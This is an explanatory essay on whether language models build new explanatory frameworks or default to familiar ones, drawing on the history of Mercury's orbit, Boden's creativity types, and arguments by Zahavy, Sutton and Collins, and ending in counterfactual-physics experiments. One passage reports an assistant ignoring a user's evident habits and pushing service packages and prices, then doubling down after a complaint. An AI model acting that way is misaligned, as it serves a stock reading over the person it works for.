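# Do Language Models Build New Explanatory Frameworks or Fall Back on Familiar Ones?

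## What the hypothesis claims

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. People now use these models for research and for decisions, including in cases where the facts fit no well-known explanation. According to one hypothesis, the design of current models makes them force the facts in such cases into an explanation they already have, instead of working out a new account of what exists and what laws govern it, as humans have occasionally done.

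### An unseen planet and a new theory

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was drifting from its computed path by about 2 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier also found that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was advancing faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives the excess as 38 arcseconds a century by his 1859 figures and 43 by Simon Newcomb's 1882 figures. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for a planet there, which they called Vulcan, during eclipses until 1908, but never found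 it.

On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory of gravity yielded the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reconstructs this episode from his manuscripts. Newton treated gravity as a force between bodies in a fixed space, whereas in Einstein's theory mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the curvature. The 43 arcseconds alone could not decide between the two theories, because a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun every three days or so, would have produced the same advance, as Batygin, Adams and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis*. The evidence against Vulcan was that nobody could find it.

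A frame is a ready-made way of explaining a situation that specifies what kinds of things are in it and how they behave. Newton's frame contained masses, a fixed space and a force. Those basic kinds and laws make up its governing ontology, and as long as astronomers kept it, they had to explain an odd orbit by another mass or another force. Einstein replaced the ontology, which changed what counted as an explanation. Frame default is explaining a situation with a familiar frame when the evidence given fits another one better. Frame construction is working out a frame that nobody supplied and the reasoner did not recall, and using it to predict new cases correctly. When Le Verrier explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, in 1859, this was not frame default, because no better frame existed and the same kind of reasoning had led to Neptune's discovery thirteen years before. An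 astronomer who still expected to find Vulcan in 1920, after Einstein had explained the orbit, would be a clear case of frame default.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write a frame and its law as a pair, P = (Σ, T), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, a study of AI agents in an invented world. Σ fixes the entities, the variables, the relations that may hold between them and the constraints that define the frame. T is a law stated in those terms. Someone working inside a given frame Σ₀ searches only the laws that Σ₀ can express, whereas frame construction means finding Σ and T together. Attempts to explain Mercury's orbit illustrate each depth of change. The Vulcan hypothesis added a body but left both terms alone, the astronomer Asaph Hall changed T, and Einstein changed both. Hall showed that the extra 43 arcseconds would follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2 (*The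 advance of Mercury's perihelion*, 2024).

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of the debate uses terms from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, and finds ideas that those rules already allowed. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which makes it possible to generate ideas that nobody could have generated before. Her example is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé opened up aromatic chemistry by proposing that benzene was one.

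Neptune and Vulcan both count as exploration in this scheme. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies relativity as transformation and move 37 as exploration. Move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, was startling but within the rules of the game. Frame construction is close to transformation, but the new frame must also predict something.

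The border between exploration and transformation is less firm than the examples suggest. Boden concedes that any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial. Hall's exponent looks superficial, but that is a judgement. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher, goes further in a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). He argues that the rules for changing rules form a space of their own, so transforming the lower space means exploring the upper one. For example, when rugby's governing board rewrites the laws of the scrum to protect players' necks, it transforms the game and also explores a space of possible games. Boden answers this line of thought by distinguishing exploration, which keeps all the initial rules of the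 search, from transformation, which does not.

Bundy's point matters for language models because a model trained on the history of science has been exposed to many changes of frame, and might explore the space of such changes. Bundy also observes that a human programmer has usually built the upper space, which is the hard part. A claim that a machine has constructed a frame is therefore weak without an account of what the experimenters supplied.

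The hypothesis concerns ideas that are new to the reasoner, which Boden distinguishes from ideas that are new to history. A model that derived relativity from texts written before 1905 would count as having constructed a frame, even though Einstein did so first, but a model trained on Einstein's work would not. Any apparent success might be due to contamination, which means that the training data contained the answer or hints to it.

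### Several authors, three claims

The hypothesis appears to have no single founding paper, and several writers have put it forward in different words. A blog post, *A line in the sand* (2025), divides AIs into the "ontologically restricted", which stay within the categories of their training, and the "ontologically open", which can leave them. Evans-Greenwood, in *Inside the Language Machine*, compares a model to a London Underground train, which can find new routes between stations but cannot lay track. He argues that rearranging "disease", "air" and "miasma" never produces the idea that invisible living cells cause illness. A LessWrong essay, *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, compares what a model knows to a bag of map fragments that it never assembles, so it would never look at the whole map and think of continental drift. The essay argues this with a "skeptic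 hat" on, and grants that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces. The most discussed version is Zahavy's 2026 argument that language models are structurally incapable of the leap Einstein made.

These authors treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The behavioural claim is that models often fall into frame default when given a case that calls for another frame. For example, a model might play an unfamiliar game by the rules of a famous one. The way to test this claim is to count such instances. The ability claim is that models cannot carry out frame construction, whatever the prompt, the budget or the tools. Failures support this claim only to the extent that experimenters tried hard to obtain a success. One clean success would refute it, but it is hard to judge whether a success is clean. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's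 *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not yet exist.

The explanatory claim is that frame default comes from an architectural gap in current models, and that more scale, better prompts or added tools therefore will not remove it. To support this claim, a researcher has to vary the architecture and hold everything else constant.

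The behavioural claim can be true while the other two are false. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) comes close to demonstrating this. The researchers gave models incomplete tables of a mathematical structure and asked for the missing part. Category theory, a branch of abstract algebra, provides two standard ways to complete such tables. In the simplest case, both fill the gap with a one-element set. The researchers then added constraints that only a three-element set satisfies, with one element staying fixed and the other two swapping places. On the main version of the task, three commercial models gave a standard completion in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct non-standard one in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across fourteen models, one of 13,300 answers gave a standard completion that the constraints had ruled out.

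A model can therefore have a very strong default and still reliably depart from it, so its usual behavior does not establish what it is unable to do. The result does not show whether models can construct new frames, because, as the researchers acknowledge, they stated the constraints and fixed the form of the answer in advance.

The ability claim can likewise hold without the explanatory one. If a network fails because its training never rewarded a new frame, the same network might succeed after different training. Those who think something is missing also disagree about what it is. Zahavy blames the lack of a body with which to simulate the world. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) suggests instead that a reasoner must suffer some physical consequence for being wrong before it will revise its postulates. Both accounts concern abduction, which is inferring a new explanation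 for a surprising fact rather than generalising over many cases or deducing from premises.

### How a language model is trained and run

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the words that actually came next more probable. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more probable. Evans-Greenwood holds that reinforcement learning only makes some existing routes easier to take, which is one of the points in dispute.

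A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so anything it learns during a task has to be in the text it can read: the prompt, any notes, and the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees, what notes it keeps and which tools it can use. The same weights can therefore perform quite differently in different harnesses.

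### Rival explanations of the same failure

If a model does fall back on a familiar framework, an architectural gap is one of several possible causes, and each implies a different fix.

| Explanation | What should remove the failure |
|---|---|
| Architectural gap | Only a different kind of model |
| Sensible preference for what is usually true | Stronger evidence for the unfamiliar frame |
| Training that rewards conventional answers | Different rewards, same architecture |
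| Poor memory or tools in the harness | A better harness, same weights |
| Weak elicitation | A better prompt or set-up, same weights and tools |

The case that models are sensible to prefer familiar frameworks is stronger than their critics tend to allow. After Neptune was discovered, small irregularities seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus. Percival Lowell searched for a "Planet X" to explain them, but no such planet existed. Batygin and colleagues explain that the irregularities vanished when astronomers revised Neptune's mass by 0.5 per cent after the Voyager 2 flyby. Newton's framework could therefore explain two of the three puzzles, but only one of them by an unseen planet. Einstein also kept working on a draft of his theory after he and Michele Besso found in 1913 that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 unexplained arcseconds in Mercury's orbit. Janssen and Renn call this "perfectly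 rational".

If familiar frames are right 99 times in 100, evidence that favours an unfamiliar frame by ten to one still leaves odds of about ten to one on the familiar one. A reasoner that chose the familiar frame would meet the definition of frame default without making a mistake. But if the unfamiliar frame is outside the hypothesis space, the set of explanations a reasoner is able to consider, no amount of evidence will lead the reasoner to it. An experiment with weak evidence cannot distinguish a reasoner that considers the unfamiliar frame unlikely from one that cannot consider it.

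Training that rewards conventional answers would produce the same behaviour for a worse reason. Futurium's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a case study that lists the model GPT-5.6 Thinking as its author, describes a user who mentioned that several people had asked about video work. The assistant replied with service packages and prices, although earlier conversations showed that this user always built and tested things before thinking about selling them. After a complaint, it proposed a more elaborate commercial operation. The study calls this error "default-frame substitution" and suggests that training models to be immediately helpful favours the most common reading of a message. One anecdote is very weak evidence of a cause, but the second reply illustrates how a model can try to correct its answer while keeping the same frame.

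The harness matters because fixed weights make a model forgetful. A commenter on the LessWrong essay remarks that anyone whose memory was wiped after each of a hundred identical debates would look shallow too. Another proposes keeping a running list of definitions in the model's view, so that it doesn't change the meaning of a symbol halfway through a proof. In Li and colleagues' basic loop, without help on how to describe the invented world, eleven models gave up the false axiom they had been taught in an average of 46.1 per cent of episodes, but none built the variables needed to replace it. Claude Fable 5.1, running in its maker's own harness, did rewrite the variables in 5 of 8 such episodes. Since both the model and the harness changed, the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that at least one language model can rewrite the variables in some harness.

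Elicitation means using a prompt or set-up to draw out an ability that a model has but does not show unasked. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examines 300 outputs from three models, half of them stories and half solutions to problems. It reports that none contained a solution that worked other than by cause and effect, even though magic would have been acceptable in the stories. The paper's interpretation, as its title indicates, is that the models had learned such solutions but did not express them. Their absence from unprompted output would be equally consistent with the models being unable to produce them. Only a direct attempt to elicit such solutions can distinguish between the two explanations.

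Several of these causes may act at once, and some of them also affect people. Another reader of the LessWrong essay objects that millions of people must have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift, though a third remembers thinking of it as a child. Boden recalls a warning from the early days of AI against "the superhuman human fallacy", which is declaring a machine a failure because it cannot match the best human intelligence, when most people cannot match it either. A failure rate for models on a task of this kind is weak evidence about their architecture until somebody has given the same task to people.

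## Arguments from how models are trained, and the replies

If a theoretical argument derived the limit from how developers train a model, it could show that the architecture is to blame, which failure rates cannot do. The best-known attempt is *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Zahavy, 2026). He argues that a language model that knew what Einstein knew could not have invented general relativity. He reasons from this one historical case and reports no experiment.

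### The case of general relativity

Zahavy takes his categories from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by what they start from and what they conclude. Suppose Newton's law is the rule, an arrangement of planets is the case, and the path of Uranus is the result. Deduction goes from rule and case to result, as when an astronomer computes the path from the law and the arrangement. Induction goes from cases and results to the rule, as when an astronomer works out the law from many arrangements and paths. Abduction starts from a surprising result and infers a case or a new rule that would explain it. Le Verrier kept the rule and inferred a new case, Neptune, while Einstein inferred a new rule.

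Einstein's theory of gravity would have been hard to reach by induction if induction works like training by prediction, which needs errors to learn from. Training computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift each weight so that the loss falls. When Einstein began in 1907, Newton's theory left almost no loss to reduce. Its one known failure, a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit, was less than one part in ten million of the planet's motion, and astronomers attributed even that to a supposed planet called Vulcan. The famous confirmation of Einstein's theory, Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came years after the theory.

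Zahavy makes this point against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sees discovery as the search for a short program that reproduces the observations. The approach works when data are plentiful. For example, a program called AI Physicist recovered conservation laws from simulated trajectories. Einstein's work could also be seen as compression, since his theory covers inertia and gravity with a single idea. Zahavy replies that the theory got longer before it got shorter. Einstein's 1913 draft had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, while Newton had one simple equation. A search for the shortest program would have rejected the draft at that stage, or would have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan, which adds little to the program's length.

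Zahavy accepts with almost no reservation that AI systems can do deduction. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, other systems reached gold in 2025, and the AI proofs of 2026 have gone far beyond that. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, and Mercury's orbit from it. It might also avoid Einstein's worst mistake. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, static fields. A program could test subsets of the assumptions until it found the false one. However, deduction cannot supply the axioms, because it starts from them.

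That leaves abduction, which Zahavy illustrates with Einstein. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Zahavy also describes Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, whatever they are made of, exactly as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, and this equivalence principle is one of his axioms. According to Zahavy, Einstein reached it by imagining a bodily sensation when no text contained the idea. A language model has only text, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of this kind of abduction.

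Zahavy's remedy is simulated physical experience. World models are neural networks that generate an environment instead of text. He expects little from those that only produce video, such as Google's Veo, since they show an apple falling merely because unsupported apples usually fall in the training footage. He puts his hope in interactive ones such as Genie, where an agent can act and observe the results, for example by cutting the elevator's cable.

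### Whether "structurally incapable" follows

Peirce's scheme doesn't support the word "structurally", because it classifies inferences by their inputs and outputs and implies nothing about what mechanisms can carry them out. Induction and abduction even overlap in it, since both can end in a new rule. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, picking the likeliest of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. He denies only that they can do abduction for which language has no template. So he thinks models can choose among existing frames but not construct a new one, and his reason has to be that they lack a body.

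But working out what happens in the elevator doesn't require a body. In a room that accelerates upward at a rate *a*, a released object of any mass moves relative to the floor with acceleration −*a*. Near the Earth, an object of any mass falls with acceleration −*g*, because its inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) and its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) cancel out. A student can see on paper that the two equations have the same form. Einstein went further and conjectured that the likeness held for all of physics, including light and clocks. Imagining a fall may have led him to that conjecture, but he is only one physicist, and there may be other routes to it. Zahavy himself counts Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in a central Sun and Marx's anger as useful intuitions, and neither of these simulates anything physical.

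If simulated experience led the same general kind of network to produce new axioms, the earlier failure would have been due to what developers trained it on. That result would support Zahavy's programme and count as evidence against an architectural gap.

The argument about the missing error signal is better, but it treats two kinds of learner as one. In 1907, a system that predicts the motions of planets would have had a loss close to zero. But a language model predicts text, and the physics texts of the time described a serious conflict. Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance, whereas electromagnetic influences took time to spread through fields. Zahavy says this conflict, not a measurement, prompted Einstein's work. He accepts that an AI could find such a contradiction in the scientific literature much as it finds a bug in a program, but he adds that finding the error is different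 from finding the fix.

A contradiction is different from an error signal, but it can do much of the same work in ruling out theories. A proposed theory of gravity fails if it still contains the contradiction, or if it does not reproduce Newton's results for weak fields and slow motion, a condition Einstein set himself early on. A program can score any number of proposals against conditions like these without new measurements. It still needs a way to come up with the proposals, however, and this part of Zahavy's worry remains.

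A theory can fit the data perfectly and still have evidence against it. Newton's theory contains two kinds of mass, inertial and gravitational, with no reason for them to be equal. By the time of the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös, experiments had shown that they were equal to one part in a billion. A Newtonian can get zero loss by writing this equality into the equations. Yet if the two masses could have differed by any amount, their equality is a remarkable coincidence, whereas a theory that treats gravity and inertia as one thing requires it. The equality is therefore strong evidence for the second theory. Einstein called the law that all bodies fall alike "uncommonly peculiar" and thought that his equivalence principle at last gave it a meaning. A reasoner who compares the two theories can take this evidence into account, even though a gradient cannot detect it. A trained model working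 on a problem writes out reasoning rather than following a gradient, so we have to test whether that reasoning can take such coincidences into account.

So the conclusion does not follow from the premises, though it might still be true. Zahavy can cite a study of orbits in which Vafa and colleagues found that a network can predict well without having learned the underlying law. A more direct test would be to train a model only on what people knew before 1911 and ask it about gravity.

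### Sutton on telling good ideas from bad

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks models can produce new ideas but cannot tell which ones are good. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argues that a system trained on examples produces things that resemble them, and when its output is good, the credit usually belongs to the source material. Truly new output departs from that material, and people call it a hallucination if the question was factual. For Sutton, discovery requires variation, evaluation and keeping what works, as in evolution or the scientific method. A purely generative model supplies the variation, but without evaluation its good new ideas are lost.

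One reply is that developers no longer train models on examples alone, and Sutton accepts it. He is criticizing "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output while it runs. He counts AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery, because their output can be evaluated by whether it wins the game, satisfies a proof checker or passes the code's tests. Claude Code is a language model in a harness, so by Sutton's standard a language model can take part in discovery if something around it evaluates its output.

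In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes such training as raising the limit on what a model can do in stages. A model that only imitates can at best match what people can write in quantity. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on automatically graded answers raises it to whatever a program can test, which in some subjects is far above human performance.

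A new frame is hard to test in this way because it has to predict new cases, and someone has to make the observations or let the model make them. Einstein's theory had no such test in 1907, and its best one came in 1919. If developers only ever grade answers to questions inside known frames, reinforcement learning will make models better at working in those frames and may never reward leaving them. The Decoder likewise calls it an open question how far systems with built-in evaluation can reach beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. The limit is on what people can reward, so an evaluator for a new subject would remove it in that subject without any change to the network.

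Another of Sutton's complaints does concern architecture. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, summarizes his argument that language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scale will be enough and continual learning will need a new design. A model with fixed weights does lose any frame it works out in one session unless the harness saves it. But frames are short enough for a model to reread at the start of every session. Zahavy's list of the physical requirements that Einstein had assembled by 1913, for example, has seven items. A model cannot easily absorb them the way a physicist does over years of use, however. Demski grants that a trained model's capacity to learn is "quite limited", but expects longer contexts and better-trained reasoning to make up much of the difference. Neither he nor Sutton measures how much less useful a frame is when it is stored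 in notes instead of the weights.

### Is the process of discovery in the training data?

One reply to the objection that models only imitate is that some of the people they imitate had new ideas, including Newton and Darwin, whose works are in the training text. A model that could predict every next word of *On the Origin of Species*, without having seen the book or anything written after it, would need some equivalent of whatever enabled Darwin to write it. On this view, learning the distribution of human writing includes learning how inventive people write and, in the limit, how they think.

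Benson-Tilsen, who researches the risks of advanced AI, anticipates this reply and thinks it is factually wrong, because text records the results of discovery and leaves out nearly all of the process. Most mathematicians do not write down their false starts, the combinations they briefly tried, or the slight hunches that made them drop an idea. He names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as exceptions who did describe how they think. With other mathematicians, he says, "You just get these leaps." Real training also differs from the Darwin example because the model is trained on the book together with a century and a half of commentary on it, and can use that commentary to predict the leap.

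He calls what is missing "originary" thinking. An idea is originary if it arises in the person who has it, even if others had it before. A child, for example, works out for itself what a chair is and attaches the word later. He says models mostly take the concept ready-made from people's use of the word.

Demski answers by citing an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which had appeared nowhere in its training. Benson-Tilsen objects that the model merely attached a new label to mental elements it already had. To Demski, this sounds like a god-of-the-gaps argument, in which each new success is dismissed as not the important thing. In Li and colleagues' terms, the model found a law, T, that was new to it, within a frame, Σ, that it already had because it knew the programming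 language. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the view that models merely repeat their training data, but it doesn't test whether they can construct new frames.

The argument about missing records applies less to reinforcement learning, which does not need them. It strengthens the ways of reasoning that led to correct answers in the model's own attempts, so a model can learn the process of discovery even though no mathematician ever wrote it down. Demski expects that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions as it reasons. Benson-Tilsen objects that evolution selected brains for how they performed over whole lives, whereas a training task is short and has a clear result. Such training does little to reinforce habits of mind that produce results only after five years on one problem. New frames have often taken that long,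 and Einstein's took eight years.

Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2025 that, in the next few years, models will probably not come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human-made ones. The AI proofs of 2026 do not quite settle this, since a new proof can use only old concepts, and his prediction was about many new concepts. He and Demski also agreed that models perform poorly on novel tasks, a claim the proofs have made outdated. Demski's main example was a conversation about category theory that went wrong as soon as he moved beyond textbook material, and he noted that he had not yet tried it with models trained to reason at length.

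In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) distinguishes new knowledge from new concepts, which such debates conflate. He argues that a model can produce new knowledge by combining old concepts. For example, he asked Claude how many pieces of avocado toast would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and learned that it was about half a billion, which presumably nobody had believed before. He is much less sure that a model can produce new concepts, and finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had hinted at them.

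His example is simpler than it looks. Someone who has only the counting numbers can write a pair such as (2, 5) to stand for "2 take away 5". Two pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) count as the same number whenever *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*, and to add two pairs, you add their first numbers and then their second numbers. The pair (4, 1) is three, and adding it to (2, 5) gives (6, 6), which is zero, so (2, 5) behaves as minus three should. This person has made a new kind of number entirely from things they already had.

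General relativity also combined existing ideas. In Zahavy's account of the field equations, Einstein started from the equation for Newton's gravitational potential, then replaced one side with Bernhard Riemann's curvature and the other with Max von Laue's tensor for energy and momentum. Even the idea of invisible living cells combines the familiar notions of animals, smallness and harm, although Evans-Greenwood says nobody could reach it from "disease", "air" and "miasma". The Roman writer Varro suggested in the first century BC that creatures too small to see might breed in swamps and cause disease.

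New concepts can be built from old ones, but ten thousand concepts yield about 167 billion sets of three, almost all of them worthless. A reasoner still needs some way to choose the few worth examining, which is Sutton's problem at an earlier stage of the search.

### Collins on new language

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks a community makes the choice of framework. He distinguishes closed domains from open ones in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. In a closed domain, such as chess, people have agreed on the objects and the rules, and computers can make discoveries that no human could. He counts mathematical problems and much of molecular biology as closed. In an open domain, scientists are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. BACON, a program that people in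 the 1980s claimed had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, worked on data that already fitted those laws, whereas Kepler first had to separate data from noise. Collins argues that work like Kepler's requires belonging to a group that invents language for what it encounters, and that language models don't belong to such a group.

Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne give the fuller version in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that new science begins in conversation among a few experts and reaches print late. Their example is an early carbon-dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those in touch with a group that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. A long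 lead has too much inductance, which slows a sudden pulse of current, but this explanation became widely known only later. A model trained on the early literature would presumably have suggested putting the capacitor on the bench.

This argument is strong on what models have access to but weak on their architecture, as Collins and Thorne partly concede. They can imagine placing a model in an expert community and letting it pick up understanding from the talk, as Collins did, although they think it would also need something like a general apprenticeship in physics. They call this dangerous, because science depends on keeping the boundaries of its expert groups, but they do not call it impossible.

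They also argue that because a model relies on patterns in what people have written, and a radically new idea at first barely appears in writing, the model will always be unlikely to produce it. But a model estimates what comes next given all the text in front of it, so an idea that is very rare in general can still be the likely continuation of a particular set of facts. Shi and colleagues' tables showed that, under the right constraints, models can almost always depart from a default they otherwise almost always follow.

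Human experts also favor familiar ideas. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a competent-looking paper by a physics professor that criticized the standard design of their detectors. They chose not to pursue it, for reasons such as never having heard of the author or the journal. One of them acknowledged the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein" but accepted it. His choice doesn't show that he was unable to entertain a new theory.

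Collins and Thorne argue that models improve on a problem because people write about it. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle, but about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne say that people had discussed the altered puzzle in print in the meantime, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. They then invented a new variant, on which a panel of models and a panel of people gave very different answers, and they predict that models will soon solve that one too. Contamination of this kind certainly happens. But if it is used to explain every success, while every failure is taken as evidence that models do not understand, the theory becomes impossible to refute. Only success on a problem that nobody had written about would count against it.

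AI agents may already be inventing some language among themselves. In *Language and Innovation*, Tony Thorne (2026) discusses a report on autonomous agents that coin words, learn one another's meanings and pass the usage on to other groups. The description he gives is ChatGPT's summary of the report, so it is weak evidence. A coined word may also be shorthand for something the agents could already say, whereas Collins requires a word for a kind of thing that the old vocabulary could not pick out.

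### A strong default and an inability

If these critics are right, an unfamiliar frame starts at a disadvantage in a language model. Whether evidence can overcome that disadvantage depends on how large the disadvantage is and whether it is finite. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes this precise. The new odds between two explanations equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other.

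Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the familiar frame, and each observation is twice as likely under the new one. If the observations are independent, the odds for the new frame after *n* of them are 2ⁿ to 1,000. If the reasoner instead starts by giving the new frame a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero after any number of observations.

| Observations | Reasoner with a strong default | Reasoner with probability zero for the new frame |
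|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the familiar frame | Familiar frame, certainly |
| 5 | About 31 to 1 for the familiar frame | Familiar frame, certainly |
| 10 | About even | Familiar frame, certainly |
| 12 | About 4 to 1 for the new frame | Familiar frame, certainly |
| 20 | About 1,000 to 1 for the new frame | Familiar frame, certainly |

After five observations both reasoners still give the familiar answer. But each observation doubles the odds against that answer, so a hundred would overcome even prior odds of 10³⁰ to 1 in its favor.

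The calculation assumes that the familiar frame cannot adapt. But a reasoner can patch it, as astronomers did when they proposed the planet Vulcan to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newtonian gravity. If the patched frame makes the observations just as likely as the new frame does, the likelihood ratio is one, and more observations of the same kind won't change the relative odds of the two frames. A model that could adopt the new frame may therefore keep patching the familiar one because its evidence doesn't favor either.

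A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so it can in principle produce any text, including a statement of a new frame such as the equivalence principle. Many harnesses discard the least likely tokens, however, which reduces their probability to zero. Even without that cutoff, a reasoner weighs only the explanations it thinks of. One that drew twenty candidates at random from the prior above would include the new frame about 2 per cent of the time, and one that drew a thousand would include it 63 per cent of the time. If the odds against the frame were 10³⁰ to 1, no feasible number of draws would be enough, even though a hundred observations would convince the same reasoner once somebody had mentioned the idea.

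Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's axioms could do the rest, so his claim is about proposing them. But a language model reads the evidence before it makes a proposal, and that evidence may make the right proposal far more likely. The size of any increase is an empirical question, which no one has yet answered by arguing from the training procedure.

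## Experiments in invented physical worlds

To measure how strongly a model holds to a familiar frame, an experimenter needs a test that the model cannot pass by remembering the answer. Models can usually pass tests of real physics from memory because of contamination, the presence of the answers in their training data. A counterfactual world, an invented setting whose laws differ from the real ones, separates reasoning from recall because the remembered answer is wrong there. If a model gives exactly the number that real physics would give, it has probably fallen back on real physics.

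*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this method on language models. The study covered GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, and *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) counts eleven altered tasks in it. In one, the model had to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. A separate question checked whether the model had understood the altered condition. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the normal ones. The models beat chance in most cases, so they had some general ability, but the familiar version of the task interfered with it.

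Those models are now several generations old. The experiment also told them the altered rule, so it tested deduction and not frame construction.

### Four stages, from observations to review

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gives a model ten or twelve observations from an invented world, written in everyday language, and asks it to propose the smallest set of rules that explains them all. Zhang's prompt says that the world's physics may differ from familiar physics. It also bans words such as "acceleration", "mass" and "friction", even to say that they don't apply, so that the model cannot bring in a ready-made theory along with its vocabulary.

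A trial has four stages. In the induction stage, the model writes its rules. In the formulation stage, it adds definitions and limits and rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them. In the prediction stage, it applies the rewritten rules to five new situations. In the review stage, it looks for errors in its earlier answers. Each stage runs in a fresh session that receives only the final text of earlier stages, so no hidden reasoning carries over.

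Zhang ran five trials per world on each of three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before collecting any data, Zhang fixed the prompts, situations and pass criteria and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change. Two models, one Claude and one GPT, judged every answer separately. If they disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers for a world, a human settled the disputed ones. This happened in all three worlds. To pass a trial, a model had to succeed at induction, formulation and all five predictions. In two of the worlds, its rules also had to be well organised, linked to one another and free of repetition.

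### A world where force sets speed

In the first world, the law is F = mv instead of Newton's F = ma, so force determines a body's speed rather than its acceleration. In the observations, a block under a steady pull moves at full speed from the first instant and stops as soon as the pull ends. Doubling the pull doubles the speed, and a block with twice the mass moves half as fast. A boulder and a pebble fall side by side at the same constant speed. This also follows from the law, because the downward pull is proportional to mass, so the pull divided by the mass is the same for every body.

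The two laws give different answers to the questions in the prediction stage:

| Situation | F = mv | F = ma |
|---|---|---|
| A steady push from rest lasts 20 seconds instead of 10 | Twice the distance | Four times the distance |
| A stone falls from a tower twice as tall | Twice the time | 1.41 times the time |
| The same push moves a block twice as heavy over the same distance | Twice the time | 1.41 times the time |
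| Somebody throws a ball off a cliff | It lands directly below the hand | It lands some way out |

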